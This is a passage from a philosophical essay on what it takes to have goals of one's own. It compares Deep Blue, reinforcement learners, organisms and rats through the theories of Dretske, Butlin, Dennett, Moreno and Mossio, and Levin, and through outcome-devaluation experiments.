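Both theories leave out something people usually expect of a creature with a goal, which is knowledge of what its action will produce. The rat's learned state connects the light with pressing, so the rat could have a belief about the light without knowing that pressing produces food. Only tests that change the value of the food could show whether it knows what the lever does.

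Dretske's theory also has a problem with timing. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, points out that the rat's state acquires its job only once it already causes pressing, so its meaning comes too late to explain why it does. The state causes pressing because it indicated the light during training, before it represented anything. Dretske's defenders can say that the meaning still points to that earlier fact, but Ludwig asks why we would not then simply mention the fact itself.

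His other objection is that beliefs have no fixed effects. Someone who believes that you have insulted her may do nothing, insult you back or secretly plan revenge, depending on what else she believes and wants. Training that connects one state with one movement cannot explain this range of responses. Lockery and Stich similarly think that the theory fits what biologists know about conditioning and could be useful in animal psychology, but is a poor model of human thought.

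A different criticism concerns Dretske's early claim that people respond to the meaning of symbols, while animals and machines respond only to the symbols themselves. Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* ("Understanding meaning as a mark of the mental"), replies that a symbol's merely having a meaning causes nothing, even in people. Some fact about the person has to cause the behaviour. If so, Deep Blue does not differ from people just because the meaning of its symbols did not itself affect its moves.

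### When a program learns its own values

If Deep Blue's rook feature lacked a meaning of its own only because a person had set its value, the features of a program that learns its values should have meanings of their own. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, tests this idea on AlexNet, a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, AlexNet labels each picture and then adjusts itself towards the correct label. Eventually some internal pattern causes the answer "panda", and it does so because it correlated with pictures of pandas during training.

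AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, which would make it an agent. Dretske would not have welcomed this conclusion. He wrote in 1993 that real intelligence could not be artificial because it has to come from learning, although he had already discussed artificial networks that learn. Butlin thinks the conditions are too weak, since AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but does not seem to be pursuing anything.

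In his view, AlexNet is not sensitive to what its answers lead to. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program receives a numerical reward after each action, and the action affects the situation it faces next. To do well, the program may have to give up a reward now to reach a better position later.

One method for learning to do this is Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts this estimate in the direction of the error

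R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program can either take 1 point and end the game, or make a quiet move that earns nothing but leads to a position where it can earn 10. All its estimates start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each adjustment is half the error. When the program first earns the 10 points, its estimate for the move that earned them rises to 5. The next time it makes the quiet move, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for the quiet move rises to 2.25, which is more than the 1 point it could have taken immediately. The program now values the quiet move more highly because of what it leads to, although no programmer assigned it that value.

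Butlin holds that a system has a goal only if it chooses its outputs as a result of learning, and the learning or reasoning behind those outputs is sensitive to their consequences over a series of interactions. He judges particular kinds of program by this standard.

| Program | Has a goal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learns to label pictures from correct answers | No | Its answers do not affect what it sees next |
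| Learns video games from the score | Yes | It learns which actions lead to later reward |
| Learns how its surroundings work and looks ahead | Yes | It uses what it has learned to choose actions for their results |
| Looks ahead using rules a programmer supplied | No | It has not learned |
| Learns from correct answers to copy a game-learner's moves | No | Its training takes no account of where the moves lead |

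Deep Blue belongs with the programs that look ahead using supplied rules, except that automatic tuning played a small part in setting its values. Butlin's view is therefore almost the reverse of the search view. Like Deep Blue, R-Max, a learning program Butlin discusses, looks a fixed number of steps ahead and takes the first action in the most rewarding sequence. But R-Max builds its own tables of what each action leads to and how much reward follows. If someone gave it finished tables instead, it could run the same search and choose the same actions, but on Butlin's account it would have no goal.

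Butlin says that such planners have little autonomy. This is a reason to give their designers more credit, but less obviously a reason to deny that the planners pursue anything. Someone who has just read the rules of chess can try to win her first game before she has learned anything by playing. Butlin could answer that she has a lifetime of other learning, which Deep Blue lacked. This answer saves his view, but it makes learning how to act in general matter more than learning chess.

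He also argues that language models trained only to predict the next word have no goals, because their predictions during training do not affect what they receive next. By the same reasoning, a language model could acquire a goal if further training rewarded it for the results of whole sequences of actions.

Learning does not usually provide the reward itself. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) notes that the reward in a game can simply depend on whether the program wins, loses or draws. This suits artificial systems that learn well-defined tasks, but animals typically have no such fixed reward function, because what they find rewarding depends on their goals at the time. If a chess program had learned all its own values, it would have found out for itself how to win, but people would still have decided that winning counted, just as the rat did not decide for itself that food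 would count.

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) considers the related question of whose purposes should determine what an AI system's states mean. An interpreter could use the designers' purposes, or could treat the system more like a wasp and ask what promotes its own survival, or the machine equivalent of survival. The book calls the answer "far from obvious". For a program trained by reward, the reward is a third candidate, and it may differ from the other two. A designer may want a program to play attractive chess but reward it only for winning. Its learned features would then have the function of helping it win.

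### Whether human purposes are borrowed too

Dennett argued that if a machine's purposes are borrowed from its designers, human purposes are borrowed from natural selection. He began with a vending machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain state. A metal slug of the right size and weight puts it into the same state, and people call this a mistake only because the machine's owners want quarters. If someone moves the machine to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, which such machines could not tell from quarters, then accepting an American quarter becomes the mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

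Most philosophers accept that a vending machine has only derived intentionality, or borrowed meaning. Dennett's next example was a robot built to protect a woman who wants to live in the twenty-fifth century and will hibernate inside it until 2401. Because she will be unconscious, the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans, and it may have to bargain with other robots. Anyone who thinks a machine can have only derived intentionality must say the same of this robot, because its designers made it to protect her. But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described organisms, including people, as survival machines for their genes. Dennett concluded that if the robot's plans have only borrowed meaning, ours do too.

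The parallel has an obvious weakness, since genes, unlike the sleeper, do not plan for the future. It seems odd that real purposes should come from something that has none. Dennett thought this was a strength, because if every purpose came from an earlier one, the chain would never end. Purposes must therefore arise at some point from a process that does not represent anything.

Dennett accepted an unwelcome consequence of his view, that some signals have no definite meaning. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, its eye may have wrongly signalled a fly or correctly signalled a small dark moving thing. If the history of selection fits both descriptions, Dennett held that no further fact settles which is right. The same could be said of Deep Blue's rook feature, which might mean "no pawns on this file" or "this rook has room to move". Dennett thought human thoughts were indefinite in the same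 way, which many philosophers refuse to believe.

Dretske agreed that the robot could acquire original intentionality by learning during its years of service, but denied that it could have any when its makers switched it on. Dennett replied that if trial and error during one life can give a state its meaning, trial and error over many generations should be able to as well. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. Cuckoos do this because the eggs contain rivals for food, but the chick does not know that. Dretske did not want to credit the chick with a belief, because he thought no beliefs were innate. James similarly distinguished the hen on her first nest from the hen that has already raised a brood.

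Dennett's argument is strongest against people who dismiss Deep Blue's states because of where those states came from. Searle can largely avoid it because he bases human intentionality on what the brain does now. He can accept that natural selection made the brain without accepting that selection gave human thoughts their meaning.

The word "borrowed" also covers two kinds of dependence. A shopping list affects the shopping only if someone reads it. The robot needed someone to build it, but it can go on protecting the sleeper for centuries while nobody interprets its states. Deep Blue was like the robot, since no person read the billions of scores that led to a move. Searle could still say that the scores were about chess only for people, but that would not mean Deep Blue needed people to interpret them before it could act on them.

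### A creature with no past

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, which philosophers call Swampman, walks home, greets his friends and appears to go on writing his articles. Because Swampman has never learned anything and has no ancestors, theories that make meaning depend on history imply that it has no beliefs or goals when it sets off for home.

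Ludwig used a similar case against Dretske. If you became convinced that you had existed for exactly five minutes, you would still explain your actions by your reasons for them, without feeling that you had to find out about your past first.

Three hypothetical chess machines with identical circuits and identical values for every feature make the problem more precise. One learned its values by playing, an engineer typed them into another, and a power surge happened to produce them in the third. Unlike Deep Blue and Block's table, these machines would choose the same moves by the same calculations. Butlin would have to say that only the machine that learned has a goal.

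Butlin accepts the corresponding conclusion that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. The word "immediately" makes this easier to believe, because Swampman could soon begin to learn. Defenders of historical theories also point out that many ordinary descriptions depend on the past. For example, a burn that looks like sunburn is not sunburn if a lamp caused it. But people seem to know what they want without studying their own history, whereas nobody expects to tell by feel whether a burn came from the sun.

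A better defence is that history provides a standard of correctness. If the power surge had given open files a large penalty, the machine would have played badly, but it would be hard to call the value a mistake. The same penalty would be a typing error in the engineer's machine and a failure of training in the machine that learned. Critics can answer that the power-surge machine also steers towards checkmate, so a value that leads it away from checkmate is a mistake by that standard. If they are right, its present behaviour is enough to give it a goal in the behavioural sense, and its history matters only to what its parts are for.

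A less fanciful version of the problem arises whenever someone copies a trained program to a new computer. Butlin attributes agency to particular running systems, not to algorithms in general, and the new system has had no training of its own. He could say the new system inherits the original's history because the copying preserved what the original learned. But an animal also inherits the results of earlier trial and error from its parents, and Dretske denied that such an inheritance could give it beliefs.

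## The view that only living things have goals of their own

Dretske and Butlin trace a system's goals to its history, while other philosophers and biologists trace an organism's goals to what it is doing now. An organism has to keep working to stay in existence, so events can go well or badly for it. On this view, nothing could go well or badly for Deep Blue, so it had no goals of its own, however skilfully it played.

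### Caring and needing

Gelernter expressed an early form of this view when he claimed that Deep Blue cared about nothing. He said it also lacked fears and needs, among other things, and compared it to a toaster, which toasts because people designed it to.

The American philosopher John Haugeland had made a similar complaint in 1979, in an article on why computers could not understand ordinary language. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* reports his point as "computers don't give a damn". They have no sense of a self that guilt, shame or embarrassment could diminish. A translator of a story about an embarrassing event has to see why it is embarrassing, and Haugeland thought only a translator who could feel embarrassment could do this.

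Neither writer explained why a brain can care and a computer cannot. Gelernter suggested that the brain gets its power from either its material or the arrangement of its parts, but this leaves most possible explanations open.

Needs are the easiest item on Gelernter's list to explain, because they don't require feelings. A geranium needs water to survive whether or not it feels anything. If needs are enough for goals, a theory can explain why organisms have goals of their own without first explaining consciousness. But a car also needs oil, so the theory has to explain why oil matters only to the driver while water matters to the plant.

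### How conditions become good or bad for an organism

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), partly in reply to the feedback account of purpose, that an organism has a stake in what it does and a guided torpedo has none. A torpedo exists whether it is running or switched off, but an organism must constantly replace its own material with material from its surroundings, and it dies if this exchange stops for good. Jonas also thought that even the simplest organisms have some faint inner life, but the rest of his argument does not depend on this.

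Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio worked out the idea in more detail in *Biological Autonomy* (2015). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism takes in energy and matter, which would disperse if nothing channelled them.
2. Membranes, enzymes, blood vessels and other parts do the channelling. Moreno and Mossio call these parts constraints, because they direct a process without being used up in it.
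3. Constraints wear out, and each depends on others to maintain it. Heart muscle needs the oxygen that the lungs take in, and lung tissue needs the blood that the heart pumps.
4. Together, these dependences form a closed network, in which every part helps to maintain others and relies on others in turn.
5. A part can therefore do its job well or badly by a standard that comes from the network. If the heart pumps too weakly, the organs that keep it alive begin to fail, and then the heart fails too.

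The standard also covers how fast each part should work, which depends on circumstances. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, point out that someone who has not breathed for two minutes needs to breathe faster, while someone who has drunk plenty on a cool day can go for hours without water.

A candle flame also helps to keep itself going, since its heat melts the wax and draws in fresh air. Moreno and Mossio exclude it because it does not have different parts that maintain one another. A car's engine needs oil to run, but running does not rebuild the engine, so a car does not qualify either.

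This account can assign functions to the organs of Swampman, the accidental copy of Davidson. His heart would have the function of pumping blood from its first beat, because the rest of his body would already depend on it.

Self-maintenance alone is a crude standard, however, because an organism either continues or disintegrates. Two living cells are doing equally well by this standard even if one is about to starve. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore added a condition he called adaptivity. An adaptive system distinguishes changes that bring it closer to the limits of what it can survive from those that move it away, and it acts to reverse the dangerous ones before it reaches a limit.

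Suppose a cell dies if its sugar falls below 10 units. One cell has 30 units and is losing 2 a minute, so it has ten minutes to live unless something changes. Another has only 15 but is gaining 1 a minute. If the first cell is adaptive, it will respond to the fall while it still has time, perhaps by swimming elsewhere. If it isn't, it will carry on as before and survive only if it happens to meet more sugar. Conditions can be better or worse for both kinds of cell, but only the adaptive kind changes its behaviour in response.

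Some of *E. coli*'s behaviour meets Di Paolo's condition. When it swims towards a chemical it cannot use, it is responding to an outside signal rather than to its own state. But it also has a receptor, Aer, that responds to changes in the cell's energy production, which is much closer to what he required.

### Agency without thought

The philosopher Fermín Fulda argued in 2017 that bacteria are a middle case between mechanism and cognition. Biologists impressed by bacteria's behaviour sometimes credit them with decisions and knowledge, and sceptics answer that the behaviour is all chemistry. Fulda thought both sides had overlooked a kind of agency that requires no representation of a goal. Such an agent responds to the opportunities and dangers around it in ways that serve its goals, and it can reach the same result by different means.

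*E. coli* growing in a mixture of glucose and lactose shows what he meant. The cells use up the glucose first, pause their growth while they make the enzymes for digesting lactose, and then resume growing. A chemist can explain each step by the molecules that switch genes on and off. A biologist can explain why these changes occur together by saying that the cell is keeping itself supplied with energy. Neither explanation requires anything in the cell to represent being well fed.

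A heat-seeking missile also adjusts its course, so flexible behaviour does not by itself show that only organisms are agents. Fulda's account distinguishes the cell from the missile only if lactose is an opportunity for the cell in a way that heat is not for the missile. Self-maintenance would explain this difference, because the cell gets energy from the sugar and uses it to rebuild itself.

Tyler Burge, another philosopher, started from the difference between what an organism does and what merely happens in it. In a 2009 article on primitive agency, he counted behaviour as an action when it comes from the whole organism, working in a coordinated way, and serves the organism's needs. A paramecium, a single-celled creature, acts when it swims. Its digestion also keeps it alive, but is a process inside the paramecium and not something the whole organism does. Similarly, a spider acts when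 it walks across a table, but not when a child moves its legs by pulling strings.

Burge did not think that a paramecium perceives anything. Sims reports in *A Continuum of Intentionality* that Burge suggested true perception might extend as far down the animal kingdom as spiders and their relatives. On Burge's account, action is therefore older than perception and much older than thinking about goals. If Burge and Fulda are right, something can be an agent without comparing possible futures, which Deep Blue did and most organisms do not.

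### From staying alive to wanting something in particular

Staying alive is too general a goal to explain why someone opens one cupboard and not another. Barandiaran and Rama try to solve this problem by extending the idea of self-maintenance from the body to behaviour. A habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it. They say that a single habit is more like a parasite than a person. But when many habits depend on one another, the network they form needs certain conditions to survive, and a particular action can support or damage it.

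On their account, goals connect individual movements with this web. They describe a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in her favourite glass. She tries the refrigerator, the pantry and a shop before she finds some in a café. If she had found none, she would have had to give up the ginger ale but could still have pursued what she wanted it for, such as feeling at ease with her friends.

Barandiaran and Rama reject the simpler idea that a goal is the state in which a system finally settles. If it were, no system could fail, because whatever happened would be its goal, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die.

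They set three requirements for behaviour that is truly directed at a goal:

- The goal has to shape the behaviour from the start. Someone who finds a 50-euro note in the street was not walking there to find it.
- The agent has to be able to correct for disturbances, or to switch to another method if something blocks its way.
- The ending has to make a difference. After a success the agent turns to something else, and after a failure it tries again or gives up in favour of another goal.

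Their test case is a mistake that infants make between 8 and 12 months of age. An adult hides a toy in one place at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it somewhere else while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant reaches for the old place. Barandiaran and Rama attribute this to a conflict between a habit of reaching, built up in the earlier trials, and a short-lived memory of where the toy went. The evidence partly supports them, since infants make the mistake more reliably after more trials at the first place, and less often if they search while standing instead of sitting.

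The infants still appear to be trying to get the toy. If an experimenter moves the box while an infant is on the way to it, the infant changes course. After searching in the wrong place, infants look more at the people around them, as though they had expected something else.

Deep Blue meets the first two requirements well, because it searched for good moves from the start of its calculation and adjusted to every reply. It does badly on the third, because when a game ended, it did nothing until people set up another. Barandiaran and Rama say that a robot may halt when it finishes a task and be indifferent to having completed it, and that failure typically has no consequences for a machine.

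The third requirement is easy to satisfy artificially. Engineers could have added a few lines of code that made Deep Blue start a game of draughts after every win and study its openings after every loss. It would then have moved on appropriately, but this would not have persuaded anyone who doubted that it cared about chess. The view therefore depends mostly on the self-maintaining web, and the requirements are better read as signs that such a web is present.

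### Aims that work against survival

A prisoner on hunger strike refuses food to make a government change its mind, and he may continue until he dies. If every goal serves the survival of the body, his behaviour makes no sense. Barandiaran and Rama can say that he is maintaining a way of life and a set of commitments that he would betray by eating. This explains why he might prefer hunger to surrender, but it explains less well why he would prefer death, since death ends the way of life as well as the body.

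People also try to change who they are. A heavy drinker who decides to stop is working against one of her strongest habits. Defenders of the theory can say that she is protecting the rest of her life from the habit, and they may be right. But if they can choose afterwards which part of a person counts as the self being maintained, they can describe any aim as self-maintenance, and the theory no longer rules anything out.

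Pacific salmon are a harder case because they have no commitments to betray. They stop feeding when they leave the sea, swim upstream, spawn and soon die. In 2011, Moreno, Mossio and Cristian Saborido argued that reproduction has a function because it maintains a form of organization that continues from parents to offspring. If so, the run upstream benefits the lineage rather than the fish that makes it. Natural selection explains the run more simply, since the salmon that made it left descendants.

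A better defence makes the weaker claim that only a system that maintains itself can have goals of its own, but that these goals need not be about maintaining itself. Similarly, people have to breathe in order to talk, but they rarely talk about breathing. The salmon and the hunger striker would then both have goals of their own, even if pursuing those goals harms them. But survival would no longer be the standard for whether a particular goal succeeds or fails, so defenders would need some other reason to think that only self-maintaining systems can have goals.

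### Mistakes about the outside world

Survival is also the wrong standard for judging many mistakes. A small bird might flee from every large shadow, although only one in twenty belongs to a hawk. If each shadow makes it perceive a hawk, it is wrong nineteen times out of twenty. But fleeing every time may be the best way to stay alive, because a wasted flight does little harm and a hawk is fatal. Judged by survival, the bird does the right thing even when it is mistaken about the hawk.

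Sims reports that Burge distinguished the conditions under which a perception is accurate from the conditions under which the animal survives. Sims contrasts this with work on plants by Paco Calvo and colleagues, which treats perception as a means of controlling behaviour and leaves out accuracy. That may be enough for plants, but an account of chess players also needs accuracy. Kasparov assumed that the knight sacrifice was missing from Deep Blue's opening book, and he was wrong whether or not the mistake affected his health.

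For Barandiaran and Rama, an error is a failure of coordination between movements, or between means and ends. This fits an infant who looks at one hiding place and crawls to the other. It fits less well if someone secretly moves the toy before the infant reaches for it, because the infant's looking, crawling and reaching would then be fully coordinated but directed at the wrong place. Barandiaran and Rama could reply that the failure appears when the infant opens the box and has nothing to grasp. But the infant was wrong about the toy before opening the box, and would have been wrong even if it had been distracted and never looked.

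Sims tries to keep a connection between survival and aboutness by ranking organisms' internal states by how far into the future their content can reach. At the low end are states directed at conditions that the organism has not yet met and must seek or avoid to keep its organization. At the high end are a person's thoughts about things that are not present. Deep Blue looked further ahead than any bacterium, but the positions it examined had no bearing on its survival, so it could misjudge one without being harmed.

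### A robot that has to keep itself going

Machines that recharge themselves date back at least to the late 1940s, when the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built small wheeled robots he called tortoises. They moved towards moderate light and turned away from bright light. When a tortoise's battery ran low, bright light no longer repelled it, so it could enter a brightly lit hutch and recharge. Many robot vacuum cleaners now return to a charging station in a similar way.

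A robot tortoise that fails to reach its hutch stops moving, but it does not fall apart. Jonas would have counted this against its having goals of its own. But the test separates machines from organisms less clearly than he suggested, because some organisms can stop too. A tardigrade, a tiny animal, can dry out, almost cease to metabolize and revive years later when it gets wet. The more important difference is that the tardigrade made its own body and repairs it after drying, whereas people made the tortoise and replaced its worn parts.

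Di Paolo tried to bring machines closer to organisms in a simulation published in 2000. He artificially evolved robots that approached lights while keeping the activity of each artificial neuron within a certain range. If a neuron's activity left that range, its connections began to change. He then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors. At first they moved away from the lights, but after a long period of internal change, some of them began to approach the lights again, although nothing in their evolution had prepared them for the swap. Their behavior had become tied to their internal stability, so restoring one could restore the other. This stability was still limited, because a neuron outside its range did not decay.

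A robot that made and repaired all of its own parts, including the ones that did the repairing, would meet Moreno and Mossio's conditions, which don't require any particular material. Someone who accepts their theory should then say that the robot has goals of its own, even if engineers built the first one. Whether the robot is alive depends mostly on how we define "alive". No existing robot comes close to meeting the conditions, since even one that can change its own battery depends on factories for batteries, motors and chips.

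Organisms also depend on their surroundings. People, for example, cannot make vitamin C and have to get it from food. But a person's body uses food to rebuild itself, and a robot with a stock of spare parts can only partly do the same. There may be no sharp point at which a machine does enough of this rebuilding itself to have goals of its own.

### Goals measured by their reach

The biologist Michael Levin thinks it is a mistake to look for such a point. In papers from 2019 and 2022, he proposed comparing agents, whatever they are made of, by the size in space and time of the largest goals they can work towards. He calls the limit of these goals a "cognitive light cone". A bacterium works to control conditions over a tiny distance and a short time. A dog's goals cover a larger area and a longer period, and a person may work for something that will happen on another continent after her death.

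Levin's evidence comes largely from the growth of bodies. Newts with extra sets of chromosomes have larger cells, but their kidney tubules are about the usual size. Several cells normally join to form the wall of a tubule, but when the cells are very large, a single cell can bend round to form it alone. In another experiment, Levin and his colleagues produced tadpoles with misplaced eyes and other organs. Most still grew into frogs with fairly normal faces, because the organs travelled by unusual routes to roughly the right places. Levin concludes that groups of cells, which have no brain, work towards an anatomical goal, since they reach the same result from different starting points and by different means.

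Levin also defines caring more broadly than Haugeland, who thought it required a self that shame could diminish. Levin says a system cares about a state if it works to correct departures from it, so caring comes in degrees and a simple machine can care a little.

This puts Deep Blue on the same scale as the hen, but it is hard to say where. Its goals covered 64 squares and ended with the game, and along forcing lines it looked about 40 plies ahead. Nobody knows how to convert that into metres or hours. Levin allows that systems can pursue goals in abstract spaces, such as the space of possible body shapes, so he could count chess as one. But then the scale no longer gives a single ranking, because goals about chess positions and goals about a hen's nest can't be measured in the same units.

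Levin and the self-maintenance theorists are partly answering different questions. Levin asks what a system works to bring about, which experimenters can test by disturbing it. Moreno and Mossio ask what makes success good for the system. The newt's cells work to produce functioning kidneys, which the newt needs to survive. Deep Blue worked to reach checkmate, but reaching it did not benefit the machine.

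### What losing meant for Deep Blue

Suppose IBM had wired Deep Blue to shut down permanently if it lost a game. The program would still have chosen the same moves. IBM would also have been the one to impose this arrangement, and the machine's parts would have lasted just as well without power. Making a system's survival depend on a result is therefore not enough to give the system a stake in that result.

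Losing a chess game did not threaten Kasparov's life either. If only the body's survival counted, he would have had no more at stake than the machine. The view can explain why the defeat was bad for him only with Barandiaran and Rama's extension from bodies to ways of life. Kasparov had built much of his life on being the best player in the world, and the defeat damaged that way of life.

Nothing in Deep Blue depended on whether it won or lost. Its team more than doubled the number of chess chips after it lost the 1996 match, and IBM retired it after it won in 1997. Its two cabinets went to museums.

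## Do animals act on a representation of the outcome?

The self-maintenance view does not require an organism to know what its behaviour will lead to. The search view has stricter conditions, which Deep Blue met and *E. coli* did not. How far the search view separates machines from living things depends on whether animals such as rats and jays choose actions by considering their outcomes. If any do, the view groups them with Deep Blue.

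A rat may press a lever because it expects food, or because pressing has become its response to a lever. It presses and eats in both cases, so watching it succeed does not show whether it acts on a representation of the outcome. The rat in Dretske's example, whose brain state came to cause pressing through reward, could be of either kind. Psychologists test which explanation is right by making the food unattractive and seeing whether the rat still presses the lever.

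### Spoiling the reward

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic experiment of this kind in 1981. As Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe it in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, it went in three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. The rats then ate some of the pellets and received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several such pairings they ate fewer pellets. A comparison group also had pellets and injections, but not together, so these rats had no reason to connect the two.
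3. The experimenters gave the rats the lever again but delivered no pellets, however often they pressed.

The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the comparison group.

The result is convincing because the rats got no pellets in the last stage. If pellets had arrived, a rat could have pressed, tasted one and learned that pressing now led to something nasty. Without them, the rat couldn't learn this during the test. It hadn't learned it in the second stage either, because the illness followed eating, not pressing. The rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are disgusting. On Edward Thorndike's older theory, reward only strengthens the link between a situation and a response. That link was equally strong in both groups, so the theory predicts that they would press equally.

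Robert Rescorla's experiments in the 1990s make it unlikely that the rats simply lost their enthusiasm for a place where they used to get pellets. His rats could press a lever or pull a chain, one of which earned food pellets and the other sucrose solution. After he paired one of these foods with illness, the rats did less of whatever had earned it. The sight of the lever may still have reminded them of the food linked to illness and put them off, so Dickinson and other colleagues used a single pole in a 1996 experiment. Pushing it left earned one food and pushing it right earned another. When the experimenters made one food less attractive, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it, although the pole looked the same either way.

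Psychologists call behaviour that passes this test goal-directed action. It depends on knowing what the action leads to and on wanting that outcome now.

In the worked example, counting checkmate as 0 devalued that outcome for the chess program, which then passed up the queen sacrifice leading to it. The rat's pressing depended on a representation of the pellets in the same sense that the program's choice depended on a representation of checkmate. However, the program used the new value the next time it chose a move, whereas a rat often has to find out that its tastes have changed.

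In 1991, Balleine and Dickinson made rats ill only once, straight after a session of pressing a lever for sucrose. The rats kept pressing as before unless the experimenters let them taste sucrose again before the test. Similarly, someone who fell ill after eating oysters may book a table at an oyster bar and realize her mistake only when the plate arrives.

The 2005 experiments tested this more closely with 16 thirsty rats that had to perform two actions in order. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the other half did the reverse. In their one session with sucrose, they performed the first action between five and six times a minute and the second between six and seven. Eight rats received lithium chloride, which made them ill, immediately after the session. The other eight received it six hours later, too late for them to associate the illness with the sucrose. The next day,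 with no sucrose available, the rats that had fallen ill immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first just as often. In another experiment, all the rats fell ill immediately, and half of them tasted sucrose again before the test. The rats that had tasted it again reduced the first action as well as the second.

Balleine and colleagues conclude that the action close to the food is controlled by a conditioned reaction to signals of food, and the earlier action by the value the rat has learned to place on the sucrose. Unlike Deep Blue, which had a single value for checkmate, a rat therefore does not have a single value for sucrose that governs everything it does. The best evidence that it acts on an idea of the outcome comes from the earlier action, which changed only after the rat had tasted the sucrose again.

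### From action to habit

In 1982, Adams reported that the effect depended on practice. Rats that had earned 100 rewards by pressing a lever pressed less after he devalued the food, but rats that had earned 500 did not. For the rats with more practice, pressing had become a habit, a response that a situation triggers whatever the outcome is now worth. People have such habits too. William James described absent-minded people who go to their bedrooms to dress for dinner, take off one garment after another and end up in bed.

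Dickinson argued in 1985 that practice produces habits only indirectly. Once a rat has learned to press steadily, it no longer experiences what happens when it presses more or less, so it loses track of the connection between pressing and food. If he was right, even brief training should produce habits when extra presses earn little extra food, as when a reward becomes available only after some time has passed. If every press has the same chance of a reward, pressing twice as fast earns about twice as much, and the rat's behaviour should stay goal-directed for longer.

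Ulrike Klossek and colleagues found something similar in children aged three and four. Some could choose between two actions, each of which played a different video clip. Others had only one action available at a time but performed each equally often. The experimenters then showed one clip until the children were tired of it. The children who had been able to choose now preferred the action that played the other clip, while the others performed both actions equally.

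A habit can survive a strong dislike of the reward. *Stimulus control of habits* describes an experiment in which rats were trained with signals that showed which of two levers would deliver food pellets. Some of the rats were then given lithium chloride to make them dislike the pellets. In a test without pellets, these rats pressed the correct lever as much as rats that had received harmless salt injections. Once pellets arrived again, they pressed less than the others, so their dislike was real but had not affected their pressing until then.

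These rats resemble Deep Blue playing from its opening book. If its team had set the value of checkmate to 0, the machine would have kept playing its stored moves, although they were in the book only because they helped it win. The Q-learning program from the discussion of Butlin would also fail the test given to the rats. If the points that its quiet move led to became worthless, the move would keep its high value until further play lowered it. An animal psychologist would therefore call the quiet move a habit, although Butlin counts such programs as having goals. Deep Blue would pass the test whenever its search reached a checkmate, but Butlin would deny that it has a goal.

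How reliably practice produces habits is now in doubt. *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (Rescorla and Colwill, 1985) reported the opposite result soon after the original finding. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues changed the value of food by changing how hungry the rats were. Rats that had learned to press a lever while hungry did not press less when well fed, unless they had already eaten the pellets on a full stomach. After long training, even this experience made no detectable difference at first, but it did in a final study that gave the rats more of it. The rats that seemed to press out of habit may therefore have had too little experience of the food when full. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five experiments in which longer training did not make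 people's responses habitual.

We therefore can't tell from the amount of practice alone whether an animal is acting on a representation of the outcome. The same rat may do so at one lever and not at another, so it is more useful to ask whether a particular rat has a goal when it performs a particular action than to ask whether rats have goals.

### Knowing the way before there is a reason to go

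A rat pressing a lever has only one step to foresee, while a rat in a maze has many. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik used a maze with 14 choice points to show that rats learn more about a place than their behaviour reveals. Hungry rats ran the maze once a day. One group always found food at the end and gradually made fewer wrong turns. A second group never found food and continued to make many. A third group found no food for ten days, then found some on the eleventh. On the twelfth day, these rats made about as few errors as the rats that had always found food.

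A single meal could hardly have taught the rats 14 correct turns. They must have learned the layout while wandering without food, and used it once they had a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning. Critics suggested that being taken out of the maze each day was already a mild reward. This might explain why the unfed rats learned anything, but not why their errors fell so suddenly. The experiment does not show how the rats used what they knew. They could have compared routes before setting off, or simply recognized at each corner which way led nearer to the food.

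Brain recordings give a more direct view of what a rat does before it sets off. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, contains "place cells", each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular spot. When the rat pauses, these cells sometimes fire in rapid sequence, in the order the rat would pass through their spots if it ran along a path. Researchers who know each cell's spot can work out the path.

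Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded such sequences in 2013 from four rats in an arena two metres square, with 36 small wells in the floor. Each day one well became "home" and regularly supplied liquid chocolate. The rats alternated between going home and searching for chocolate in one of the other wells. Because the search ended somewhere different each time, a rat usually had to get home by a route it had not just practised. *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, a review of this research, reports that when the rats were away from home, the sequences were strongly biased towards paths that began where the rat was and ended at that day's home well. The review also describes an earlier experiment by Singer and colleagues in a maze with two choices. Once the rats were choosing correctly more than 85 per cent of the time, the forward sequences just before a choice were more likely to follow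 the correct path than the wrong one.

More recently, *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* reported recordings from the three seconds before animals left their starting wells. The neural sequences already differed depending on where an animal was about to go.

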